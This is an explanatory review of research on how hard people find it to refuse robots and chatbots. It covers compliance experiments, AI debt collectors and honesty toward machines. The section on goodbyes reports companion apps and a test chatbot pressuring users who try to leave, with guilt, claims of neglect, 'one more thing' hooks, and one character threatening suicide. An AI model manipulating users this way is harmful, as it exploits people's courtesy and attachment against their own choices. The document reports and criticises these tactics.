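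These numbers probably overstate what the chatbot could achieve outside an experiment. The conversation ended once people chose yes or no, and everyone then answered the same closing questions, so saying yes meant no extra work. For the star-rating result, the researchers also dropped 22 people who had refused to give a rating, roughly a quarter of those asked if the groups were about equal in size. Someone who won't click on a star will probably refuse a long questionnaire too, so dropping these people raises the rate of agreement even if the small request has no effect.

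To see how much this could matter, suppose that 60 out of 100 people would agree to the questionnaire in any case, and that 24 of the other 40 refuse the star rating. Leaving out those 24 raises the agreement rate from 60% to 79% (60 out of 76). The odds of agreement rise from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 3.75 (60 to 16), which is 2.5 times as high and matches the reported effect. The true share of willing people may have been different, but the technique could have had a much smaller effect than the published figure suggests.

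*Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lee and Liang found a strong foot-in-the-door effect with a robot. The effect did not depend on how credible the robot seemed or how well it performed. In the chatbot experiment, the effect was likewise no larger for people who felt more strongly that somebody was there. These results make sense if people comply because they want to be consistent, which doesn't require a partner whose feelings they could hurt. If so, a foot-in-the-door result is weak evidence that people extend politeness norms to machines, since a plain web form could use the same sequence of requests.

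The "door-in-the-face" technique depends more on the other party. The asker makes an outrageous request, accepts the refusal and then asks for something smaller. This seems like a concession, so people feel they should make one in return. In Robert Cialdini's original experiments, roughly half of people agreed to the smaller request, compared with 17% to 33% without the technique.

Büttner and colleagues used a humanoid robot in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany, to test whether people are more likely to agree when a large request comes before a small one. The robot asked 53 passers-by to spend two hours a week for two years introducing international students to German culture. If they refused, it asked them to help at a single two-hour event. Another 49 people heard only the smaller request, and 25 of them (51%) agreed. In the first group, 13 people accepted the two-year commitment and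 nine of the remaining 40 accepted the single event, so 42% agreed to something. That rate is slightly lower than in the group that heard only the smaller request, though the difference could be due to chance.

Surprisingly, 13 people, a quarter of those asked in Goslar, agreed to two years, compared with between 0% and 8% who accepted the outrageous request in Cialdini's experiments. The robot had told people to answer yes if they could see themselves doing it "in principle", so many of them probably did not think they were making a commitment. A promise to a robot on a shopping street may also feel less binding than a promise to a person. If so, a robot could get many people to agree to help, but few of them would follow through.

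Machines can also do people a favour before asking for something. In an experiment by Fogg and Nass, described by Büttner and colleagues, 76 people worked on a task with a computer agent that was either helpful or less helpful. The agent then asked for help creating a colour palette, and the people who had worked with the helpful one were willing to spend more time on it. Repaying a favour is closer to a politeness norm than the foot-in-the-door technique is, because it makes sense only if somebody has done you a favour.

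Sandoval and colleagues had a robot play rock-paper-scissors with people and ask for a small favour during the game, either for free or in exchange for money. When the robot later asked for help with a second task, the people it had offered money helped less than those it had asked for free. The researchers thought some participants might have mistaken the offer for a malfunction. Similarly, in the library-book experiment, a dollar made strangers no more willing to write in the book.

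### Apologies, sadness and fear

Refusing a machine that seems to be suffering might feel cruel. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 244 people worked with a chatbot they knew was an AI to label pictures. The chatbot got the first 12 pictures right and the last eight wrong, then apologised and blamed dust, poor cooling and long hours. The researchers varied whether it was called "Jamie" or "AI-Bot-002", whether it expressed sadness and self-blame or just stated the facts, and whether it used emojis.

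When the chatbot expressed feelings, people's stated willingness to help it rose from 3.76 to 4.11 on a five-point scale. The name and the emojis had no detectable effect on willingness. All three features made people more comforting in the conversation, which the researchers scored from 1 to 9, with 1 to 3 meaning no emotional support. They reported the averages as logarithms, which convert back to a typical score of about 3.0 when the chatbot expressed feelings and 2.2 when it did not, so people gave it little comfort in either case. The typical score reached about 4.4, the level of telling the chatbot not to worry, only when the name, the feelings and the emojis were combined.

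Participants in this experiment also only said whether they would be willing to help, for example by correcting a wrong label, and didn't have to do it. More empathy may not mean more help. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Holm and colleagues with a robot that got stuck, which suggests that a robot may get more empathy by beeping but more help by asking in words, which make it clear what to do.

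Some robots' displays of feeling have changed what people do. *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Moshkina (2012) in which people responded sooner to a robot's request to evacuate when it seemed nervous and afraid. But a robot that seems afraid also suggests that the danger is real, so people may have moved for their own safety rather than to spare its feelings. The paper also describes an experiment by Wills and colleagues (2016) in which people gave more to charity when the robot collecting the money looked at them and used humanlike facial expressions. Complying did cost people money, but they may have cared about the charity, and the livelier robot may have just held their attention for longer.

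Designers have also tried to make helping fun. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) compared playful requests with spoken and emotional ones in a virtual reality study of 24 people. A virtual street is an easy test for any such appeal, because stopping to help there doesn't make anyone late for work.

### Pressure that backfires

Pushing people can make them less willing to go along. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom to choose seems threatened. Cox and colleagues measured it with 158 Americans, who each imagined two situations. In one of them, for example, they had high blood pressure and were planning to eat fast food. They told a chatbot what they intended to do, and it tried to change their minds. A direct version told them what they should and should not do. A polite one said that it respected their choice or asked whether they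 had considered something else. A third seemed to let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself, with plenty of "um" and "uh". Participants rated the messages on seven-point scales:

| Style | Threat to freedom | Anger | Surprise | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.75 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 3.44 |
| Slips and corrections | 2.83 | 2.39 | 2.52 | 3.00 |

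The polite chatbot provoked the least resistance and seemed the most persuasive, although its average persuasiveness rating was below the middle of the scale and some people found it boring. The dinners were imaginary, and the chatbot was giving advice for the user's or society's benefit, not asking for anything for itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how to avoid annoying people than of how to get a favour from them.

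However, Cox and colleagues mention a much larger experiment, with thousands of users, in which fillers and interjections made people more likely to comply with a voice agent. The results may differ because their own chatbot's slips revealed a judgment of the user, while an ordinary "um" only makes a voice sound more human.

It is also unclear whether humanlike machines provoke more or less reactance. Ghazali and colleagues found that commands about diet annoyed people more when given as text than when given by an expressive robot. Roubroeks and colleagues found the reverse for advice about sustainability, especially when the language was controlling. A bossy manner seems to be a mistake in either case. Faber and colleagues describe a study by Saunderson and Nejat (2021) in which people were more willing to follow a robot introduced as a peer than one introduced as an authority.

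Reminding people that they can refuse reduces reactance. Carpenter and Pascual compared direct requests, polite requests and direct requests followed by a phrase such as "but you are free". Cox and colleagues report that the reminder made the request feel less threatening and got more people to comply than either of the others. This makes norm exploitation harder to measure, because a high rate of agreement could come from strong pressure to say yes or from unusually little pressure.

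A robot can also lose people's help by asking too often or at a bad moment, which may annoy them. For this reason, in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues tried to predict when people in an office would help a robot. Most experiments can't show the effect of repeated requests because each participant hears only one.

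### Children

There is very little evidence on whether children find machines harder to refuse than adults do. In the closest experiment (Kahn and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 or 15 played with a humanoid robot until an experimenter interrupted the game and put the robot in a closet, over its objections. In interviews afterwards, most said the robot was intelligent, had feelings and deserved fair treatment, though the 15-year-olds believed this less than the younger children did. But the children never had to decide whether to heed the robot's objections, because the experimenter put it away.

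Believing that a robot has feelings should make it harder to refuse, which is a reason to expect younger children to comply more. But children can also be cruel to robots, and Liang and colleagues cite research on robots in public places that had to escape from children who were abusing them. A child who pities a robot when alone with it might treat it quite differently in a group of friends.

*Somebody help me, please?!* (2018), a design guide for mobile service robots, recommends that robots in public avoid asking children or elderly people first, because a robot can't easily detect whether they are able to help. Whether they would find it harder to say no is a separate concern, and it would matter more if a chatbot asked for a child's time or personal details than if a robot asked for a door to be opened.

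### Compliance owed to the experimenter

In these experiments, people did the most demanding favour for a robot that had no face and didn't speak. Faber and colleagues gave 44 students a short computer task, told them the experiment was over, and left to arrange their course credits. The robot, a table on wheels, then rolled in carrying a tablet that displayed an invitation to volunteer for a 300-question survey. Thirty-two students picked up the tablet. They could stop after every 25 questions, and the average across everyone was about 107 questions. At five seconds a question, that is about nine minutes of unpaid work.

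The robot's height seemed to matter. Students answered an average of 133 questions for a 95-centimetre version and 81 for a 132-centimetre one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They also felt less uncomfortable with the shorter robot and more often described it as cute or nice. Tall people tend to be more persuasive than short ones, so the researchers argue that designers can't assume findings about people will carry over to robots.

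It isn't clear whom these students were helping. They were waiting in a robotics laboratory, with nothing else to do, for a researcher to come back with their credits. The survey looked like research, and they could reasonably have assumed that somebody in the building wanted the answers. Some said they just wanted to help, and others said they were curious. Ignoring the tablet might have felt like letting down the researcher, in which case they were responding to the researcher rather than to the table.

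The same doubt applies to most of the other results. Nao made its plea in a laboratory with cameras running. In Goslar, researchers from the university walked people over to the robot and waited nearby. *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* describes an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues in which people ignored a command from a robot but responded when a human made the request through a remote link. This result and the success of the screen that showed an operator's face suggest that people comply more readily when they can see a person behind the machine. A researcher could separate the robot's influence from that of the people involved by having a robot make the same request where people believe that nobody will ever learn how they answered.

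People may also comply with a robot because they trust it. Büttner and colleagues mention experiments in which people watered a plant with orange juice because a robot told them to, or followed a robot's escape route towards a fire. The participants may have assumed that the robot knew something they didn't, so these results don't show that they complied because refusing felt awkward.

The wider literature has the same weaknesses. A search of research published up to August 2019 found 60 studies of robots trying to persuade people. Most took place in laboratories, usually with a hidden person controlling the robot, and only 12% were field studies. More than half of the persuasion strategies borrowed from human psychology had at least a marginal effect, but hardly anyone had repeated the tests. Results for a robot's personality and manners were mixed. A robot's physical presence, speech and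 gaze worked more consistently. This could be because of social pressure, or because a talking robot is harder to overlook than a leaflet.

It seems likely that machines can sometimes make refusal uncomfortable enough to change what people do. The switch-off experiment is the best evidence, because only the plea differed between the groups and people cited pity and the robot's wishes when they explained their choice. Hardly anyone has tested requests that would make people lose real money or give up personal data, so the size of the effect in those cases is unknown.

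Novelty could also account for some of the compliance. Only two of those 60 studies followed people over a long period, one for six weeks and the other for six months. Meeting a robot for the first time is interesting, and people may play along to see what happens. One of the students who gave up on the 300-question survey said that "it was fun at first and then like okay... enough".

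## What happens when a chatbot resists a goodbye?

Like the robot Nao, companion apps sometimes plead with people, often when the user tries to leave. People soften departures much as they soften refusals, because leaving without a word suggests the other person's company wasn't worth having. But someone who says goodbye to a chatbot, instead of closing the app, gives it a chance to object.

Julian De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, and his colleagues have done the most detailed research on what happens when a user says goodbye to a chatbot. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) summarises their audit of how popular apps reply to a goodbye and their experiments on how people respond.

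In records from three apps, the team found that users said farewell in about 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones. A plea to stay that follows a goodbye can therefore reach only a minority of conversations, though the users it reaches may be the more attached ones. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to an AI when the experiment ended, and they reported much more distress about the separation than those who did not. Making the AI seek a relationship affected goodbyes only among people who had used it repeatedly for a month, not among those who had used it once. However, the researchers did not assign people to these two groups at random, so the longer use may not explain the difference.

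### What the apps reply

The Harvard team held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After the chatbot answered four messages, the team sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies into six tactics and almost always agreed.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
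| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 16% |
| Restraint | Acts as if the user needs permission to leave | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies contained more than one tactic. The researchers call all six tactics manipulation, although polite hosts also say "leaving already?" to guests.

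The rates varied widely between apps. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellbeing, used none.

The researchers usually give a figure of 37.4%, which is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. An early abstract gave a rate of 43%, and the 2026 summary gives only "over one-third". These averages count every app equally, however many people use it, so none of them describes the typical user.

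Role-play may explain some of the replies, but it can't explain all of them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover might well describe grabbing the user's arm. But Replika, which gives each user a single companion, used the tactics slightly more often than Character.AI did. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave, though one app is too few to show that its purpose made the difference.

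The researchers sent all 1,200 goodbyes, each at the end of a brief new conversation. The rates therefore describe how the apps responded to new users, and long-term users may get different replies.

A later audit found similar behaviour when a user threatened to leave for good. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested five companion apps in November 2025 and told each one they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Linky's asked why they would do that, and Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel "our chats". HiWaifu's tried mildly to make them feel guilty, then walked away. Paradot sent only a picture of its character with a blank expression.

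Rauh and colleagues sent only one such message per app, so their results can't give a rate. Cancelling also differs from logging off for the night, and many businesses ask departing customers for a reason. Still, Replika was in both audits, and its character was still questioning a user who wanted to leave. The apps also encouraged attachment early, with characters often claiming a connection with the user soon after they first spoke and some expressing worry when the user had been away.

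FlowingData quotes a 2025 report by the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, in which two AI children's toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, the group tested four toys sold for children aged 3 to 12, including a teddy bear and a stuffed rocket. The testers were adults, so the report can't show whether a child would have stayed.

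### How much longer people stay

To measure the effect of these replies, the Harvard team had people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants then chose one of three ready-made farewells, and Jessie gave one of six replies, assigned at random. An "End Conversation" button appeared, but people could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers analysed 1,161 participants, roughly 200 for each reply. The table gives the averages after the goodbye:

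| Jessie's reply | Messages | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: wished the person a calm and peaceful day | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| Pressure to respond: complained of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Restraint: grabbed the person's arm and forbade them to go | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
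| Fear of missing out: had "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral reply did, and the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The best known result, that the tactics raised engagement "up to 14x", refers to the number of messages people sent after the curiosity hook (the "one more thing" reply). They sent an average of 3.60 messages after the hook, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. That is nearly 16 times as many, but the 14x figure counts only the increase over the neutral group.

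The multiple is so large because hardly anyone replied to the neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the hook added a little over three messages, of about five words each, and 82 seconds. The other tactics added 0.7 to 1.4 messages and 26 to 47 seconds. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that users "stayed on the apps longer", but the researchers measured this only among paid participants talking to Jessie, not among users of the apps they had audited.

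The neutral reply also closed the conversation, while the other five left something open. Someone told there is one more thing to say will naturally ask what it is. A harmless question, such as whether to save the chat, might also have drawn an answer, but the experiment didn't test one. It therefore can't separate the effect of emotional pressure from that of an unfinished conversation.

Jessie sometimes kept pleading after the first reply. It asked one participant who was trying to leave, "Don't I matter to you at all?" and said it feared being left alone again. The later messages in such conversations therefore responded to several appeals.

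The experimenters also told participants to say goodbye when the 15 minutes were up, so some may have been happy to keep chatting. A user who says goodbye on a real app presumably has a reason to leave, which should make the same plea less effective.

### Did politeness keep them there?

After the chat, participants rated how guilty, angry, curious and eager to continue they had felt when Jessie answered their goodbye. The researchers used mediation analysis to test whether a reply changed a feeling and whether that feeling predicted how much people wrote or how long they stayed.

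Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. Curiosity helped explain the hook's effect on all three measures. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for every tactic, but not the extra time. Some people apparently resisted the pressure by writing back to complain. The emotional neglect tactic seems to have made people less curious, perhaps because Jessie came across as needy.

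The guilt result is evidence against the idea that people stayed because leaving felt unkind. It is weaker evidence against the idea that manners played a part, because the questions covered remorse and wanting to apologise, and a person can tell a chatbot to take care out of habit without feeling either. The analysis also relies on what people remembered feeling. Someone who had just argued with Jessie might report more anger because of the argument, in which case the extra messages would have led to the anger rather than resulted from it.

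Two of the researchers coded what people wrote in 250 of the conversations that continued, 50 for each tactic. Of these, 42.8% contained a courteous reply, 30.5% showed curiosity and 14.8% contained a negative reaction. (A conversation could count in more than one category.) One participant assured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Another, whose arm Jessie had supposedly grabbed, offered to come back after eight that evening. Others were less polite, and one wrote that Jessie was about to stop existing.

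The 42.8% covers only conversations in which the person wrote at least one more message, so it excludes anyone who left without answering. The researchers did not code the neutral group, whose few replies may have been just as polite. Someone who stays out of curiosity can also write politely, so the figure doesn't show what share of people stayed because of politeness.

The differences between the tactics are more informative:

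| Tactic | Courteous replies among those who kept writing | Average messages across everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | 55.3% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | 54.2% | 0.93 |
| Restraint | 43.5% | 1.59 |
| Pressure to respond | 39.1% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | 22.4% | 3.60 |

Broadly, the tactics that drew the most courtesy kept people the least. The curiosity hook, which produced the 14-fold increase, drew the least courtesy, and every coded reply to it showed curiosity. This suggests that politeness was not the main reason people stayed.

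Many of the extra messages were refusals to stay. In three-quarters of the coded conversations, people said again that they were leaving. These messages counted as engagement in the experiment, even ones like "You can't stop me". A company that judged its chatbot by the number of messages users sent would count these repeated goodbyes as a success.

Courtesy therefore probably leads some people to send about one more message before leaving. That takes little effort, and they could have avoided it by clicking the button. The experiment is decent evidence that people use conversational manners with a chatbot that tries to keep them talking, but weak evidence that those manners keep them in the conversation.

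### Longer relationships

The researchers had expected guilt to have little effect because fifteen minutes may be too short for it to develop. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, they varied how long people chatted before saying goodbye. The curiosity hook worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and did not change enjoyment.

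This shows that the hook works without much of a relationship. It is weak evidence about pleas that rely on one, because the researchers tested only the hook, and people can want to know a secret without much affection for the person keeping it. Some users are also far more attached to their companion than someone who has spent fifteen minutes with Jessie. According to Harvard Gazette, De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

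In interviews, such users do describe a sense of obligation. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. She recalled that the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". When she logged back in several years later, the companion said it had missed her.

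Sometimes the pressure began long before a goodbye. A student told his companion on ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He dropped the subject of his studies to ask what was worrying it. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved it. She swore repeatedly that she did, but it would not accept her answer. Participants told Chen and Hiniker that such pleas worked on them and that they felt obliged to look after their companions.

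In the most extreme case, a woman was in a relationship with a user-made character on Character.AI, based on a character in a book who had a mental illness. He had become possessive, criticising her dress before a party, and when she tried to break up with him, he threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her. The relationship ended, and she is now scared to try another.

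These accounts are the best evidence that refusing a chatbot can become socially difficult over time, somewhat as refusing a person is. Participants in the experiment got pleas of neglect from a chatbot they didn't know, while these users got them from one they had been looking after. But there were only 16 users, and the researchers found some of them through their public posts about AI relationships, so the accounts can't show how common the feeling is. Some people also struggle to leave for reasons other than consideration for the chatbot. One man went back to the app Kindroid because its characters waved and moved their mouths when they talked.

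### What it costs the company

Keeping people for another minute could hurt a company if it drives them away later. In a final experiment, 1,137 Americans read a goodbye to a companion from a fictional company, and then either one of the same five manipulative replies or a neutral one. They rated, on 100-point scales, how likely they would be to stop using the app, whether they would criticise it to others and whether the company deserved to be sued.

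Restraint and neglect did the most harm. The average intention to stop using the app was 74 after restraint and 70 after neglect, compared with 46 after the neutral reply. The average ratings for deserving to be sued were 37, 31 and 17, in the same order. Pressure to respond also made people more inclined to leave and to complain. Premature exit did little harm, and the curiosity hook did no detectable harm on any measure, although it had kept people talking the longest.

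Participants only imagined using the app, so they might not act as they predicted. The neutral reply had also become rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the gentler tactics look better by comparison. After the experiment with Jessie, however, some participants found one another on Reddit and, unprompted, compared the chatbot to clingy friends and abusive former partners.

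If the ratings are right, a company that wants to keep its users has good reason to stop using guilt and grabbing, but little reason to give up the fear-of-missing-out hook. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing manipulation when a chatbot uses the fear of missing out. But when the researchers asked directly, participants rated all five tactics, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral reply.

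According to the 2026 summary from Harvard VPAL, people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. The promise of "one more thing" might therefore become less effective once users learn to recognise the tactic. Each experiment tested only one goodbye per person, so the experiments can't show whether the promise would still work the tenth time.

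## Is a machine easier to refuse than a person?

Most experiments on robots and chatbots don't include a person who makes the same request, so they can't show whether a person would have been harder to refuse. The studies that do include one get very different results. People followed a rule from ChatGPT as often as a rule from a stranger, but borrowers repaid much less when an AI debt collector phoned them than when a human one did. To reconcile these results, it helps to consider whether saying no would let anybody down and whether people knew they were dealing with a machine.

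### A costly rule with no purpose

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people follow a pointless rule as readily from an AI as from a person. In December 2025, 977 Americans each saw 20 coins on a screen, worth ten cents apiece. One coin vanished every second, and participants could press a "Stop" button at any time to keep whatever was left. The instructions also told them to wait until a minus sign on the screen turned into a plus, although waiting helped nobody and there was no penalty for stopping sooner. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so anyone who obeyed lost at least $1.20 of a possible $2.

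The instructions told about half of the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule. The rest were told that it was chosen by another user of Prolific, the website where they had all joined the study. When ChatGPT had set the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% when a person had. The researchers had predicted that more people would follow the human's rule, but a further test ruled out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points in either direction. Participants had noticed who set the rule, since they had to name the rule setter correctly before they could start. They also felt more strongly that the human's rule came from a real person (3.43 on a five-point scale, against 2.45 for ChatGPT's).

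This is weak evidence that a machine is as hard to refuse as a person, because the task hardly involved refusing anyone. The rule setter wasn't waiting for an answer, would not find out what participants did, and lost nothing if they pressed the button early. The social cost of refusing (s in the condition v + s > c) was therefore probably close to zero in both groups. The two groups would then behave alike even if people were never courteous to machines.

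Nearly two-thirds of participants still gave up money to follow the rule, and some of them seem to respect rules for their own sake. In follow-up questions, which could also affect their pay, 35% of those given ChatGPT's rule and 37% of those given a human's said they would obey no matter how few people disapproved of breaking it. Other participants' answers depended on how many people disapproved. The share who said they would obey rose from 44% in each group if hardly anyone disapproved to 74% for ChatGPT's rule and 80% for the human's if almost everyone did. The difference between 74% and 80% could be chance.

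Participants may also have followed the rule as a favor to the researchers, who wrote the instructions, put the rule on the screen and paid them in both groups. In an earlier experiment that Suri and Kube worked on, compliance hardly changed whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, an opponent or an anonymous stranger. If people obey an opponent about as readily as an ally, they are probably not obeying out of kindness to whoever set the rule.

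Suri and colleagues also asked participants to rate how close they felt to ChatGPT and to another Prolific user, on a scale from 1 to 11. The averages were 3.9 and 5.7. Closeness made no detectable difference in the coins task, where 66.8% of those who felt relatively close to ChatGPT followed its rule, compared with 61.7% of those who felt distant. The difference was clearer in the follow-up questions, where 51% of the closer group said they would obey ChatGPT's rule if hardly anyone else disapproved of breaking it, compared with 37% of the distant group. The figures for the human's rule were almost the same, at 50% and 38%.

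People might therefore comply more with an AI agent they feel close to, which would matter most for companion apps. But the researchers did not vary closeness. The people who felt closer also believed more strongly that everyone should follow rules in situations like this one, so a general readiness to go along with things could explain both answers. They also rated their closeness after the task, so their own behaviour may have affected the rating.

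### Phone calls about unpaid debts

A debt collector asks people for something they would often rather not give, and waits for an answer. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a large online lender in China that uses human and AI callers to phone people who have missed a payment. Each month the lender took a random tenth of the larger new cases and split them in half. Human callers handled one half throughout. AI callers handled the other half from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and then human callers took over. The economists analysed borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time.

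One comparison covered only the first call that each borrower answered on the first day of calling, adjusted for the time of day. Borrowers hung up within ten seconds about as often on the AI as on human callers. But the AI calls lasted 28 seconds on average, about half as long as the human ones. Borrowers who spoke to an AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay that day.

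Borrowers were also less likely to keep a promise to an AI. Those who promised a person they would pay were 20 percentage points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised an AI, even though human callers accepted promises to pay by the end of the next day and the AI counted only promises to pay the same day. Among people who spoke to an AI, those who promised were 13 points more likely to pay that day than those who did not. Among people who spoke to a human, the difference was 25 points. Borrowers who already intend to pay are more likely to promise, so these figures don't show how much the promise itself increased payment, but they suggest that a promise to a machine felt less binding.

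Some promises recorded as broken may never have been made. A research assistant read 200 transcripts of AI calls and found no promise in 16 of the 100 calls where the software had recorded one, and a promise in 5 of the 100 where it had recorded none. If the mislabelled borrowers who had promised repaid as often as other promisers, and those who hadn't repaid as often as other non-promisers, correcting the labels would raise the repayment rate for promises to the AI by about 3 points, leaving most of the 20-point gap.

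### How long the gap lasted

A second comparison shows what happened when human callers did not take over. The lender left almost all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less with AI callers permanently, while slightly larger ones went to human callers by the sixth day at the latest. Choi and colleagues compared borrowers just below and just above that line. The table shows how much less the lender had collected from the borrowers with more AI contact, in percentage points of the overdue amount:

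| Days past due | AI for four days, then people | AI throughout, small debts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 360 | 0.7 | 5 |

In the randomised experiment, AI callers had collected a third less than human callers on the first day of calling, a gap of 9 points. The gap grew to 12 points by the fifth day, then closed quickly once people took over. With small debts, it kept growing for about a month. The small-debt figure for day 2 probably understates the difference, because AI callers still handled some of the larger debts then.

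Among the small debts, borrowers with poor credit scores had the largest long-run gap. Choi and colleagues suggest that reliable borrowers mostly need a reminder, which a machine can give about as well as a person, while others need persuading. This fits the idea that people respond similarly to machines and humans when they already have good reason to comply, but differently when compliance depends on pressure. However, borrowers with poor scores may also have had more complicated problems that a scripted caller could not discuss.

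Four days of AI calls had a small but lasting effect on repayment. A year later, borrowers whom an AI had called first had still repaid about 1% less of the original debt than borrowers called only by people. Among those called only by people, 60% missed the next monthly payment. The rate was 2.3 percentage points higher for borrowers whom an AI had called first, and still 1.3 points higher for the twelfth payment.

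Choi and colleagues think that contact with an AI makes borrowers feel less attached to the lender. To check whether any weak first contact would have the same effect, they looked at borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced human. These two groups paid 1.5 and 1.1 points less, respectively, on the first day, but the gap disappeared within days.

That comparison is weaker than it seems, because the human gaps were small to begin with. About 8% of the AI's first-day gap remained after a year (0.7 of 9 points). If 8% of the weekend gap had remained, the difference would have been about 0.1 points and very hard to detect. The economists acknowledge that an equally ineffective human might have done the same lasting harm. Borrowers may have resented the machine, or they may have learned that paying late had few unpleasant consequences.

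### What the debt results can show

Human callers had some advantages unrelated to courtesy. They phoned each borrower about 1.4 more times a day and sometimes called relatives or colleagues, which adds embarrassment. Comparing only the first answered calls mostly removes these differences, because it excludes later calls, and calls to other people were rare on the first day.

The difference in conversational skill between the AI and the humans remains. The AI sorted each answer from a borrower into one of seven categories and gave a scripted reply. If the answer fitted none of them, for example because the borrower was shouting, the AI read its closing lines. A human could ask questions, bargain and notice hesitation. Borrowers who promised nothing were also 6 percentage points more likely to pay that day if they had spoken to a human, so the human advantage did not depend entirely on promises.

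These callers also predate today's models. The last of the six versions in the study had replaced the others by October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One series of upgrades increased repayments over the first five days by 3 points but did not detectably reduce the long-term damage. A current model would probably get more promises, but it is harder to predict whether people would feel bound by them.

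Borrowers could probably tell that they were talking to a machine. Choi and colleagues describe the voice as "easily recognized as not human", though nobody asked the borrowers whether they thought so. The sample script opens by asking for the borrower by name, much as a human caller would. Since borrowers didn't hang up sooner, they either took a while to notice or were willing to keep listening to a machine.

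The lender also assigned a human caller to everyone the first time they fell behind. A borrower who got a machine the second time might have concluded that the lender cared less about this debt. Choi and colleagues doubt that this belief would last through a year of calls from people, but it could explain some of the difference in the first few days.

Paying a late debt is also different from doing a favour. The borrowers owed the money, and both the AI and the human callers warned them about their credit records, so some would have paid whoever phoned. The results are therefore good evidence that this AI pressured borrowers less effectively than human callers did, but they don't isolate the discomfort of being impolite. After subtracting callers' wages, the economists found that the AI did about as well as human callers on small debts but worse on larger ones.

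### Lying to a machine

People may find machines easier to refuse because they care less what a machine thinks of them. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, tested this with people recruited from two universities in Zurich. Participants flipped a coin ten times, usually at home, and earned 2 Swiss francs for each winning toss they reported. Nobody could check the results, so lying carried no risk. The researchers varied how participants reported them:

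| How people reported their tosses | Reported wins |
|---|---|
| Voice call with a person | About 54% |
| Typed chat with a person | 56% |
| Automated system with recorded human voices | 60% |
| Online form | About 62% |

If everyone reported honestly, wins would average 50% of reported tosses. The researchers estimate that people who spoke to a person falsely reported 7.6% of their losing tosses as wins, compared with 23.4% for those who used the form. People who typed to a person were almost as honest as those who talked to one. Hearing a recorded human voice did little to increase honesty, although the "computers are social actors" theory implies that a voice should make people behave as if someone were there.

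People who reported to a machine were almost three times as likely as those who reported to a person to claim eight or more wins, which would look suspicious. Scores of six or seven, which are easier to believe, were about equally common in both groups. This suggests that participants reporting to a person protected their face by avoiding lies that would make them look dishonest. Refusing a reasonable request can also make someone look bad, so it should be easier when no one is there to judge them.

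In a second experiment, participants could choose between the form and the call. People who had reported more wins in an earlier round were more likely to choose the form, by about 4 percentage points for each extra win. They seem to have been avoiding an uncomfortable conversation, like the Chicago households that stayed away from the door when they knew a fundraiser was coming.

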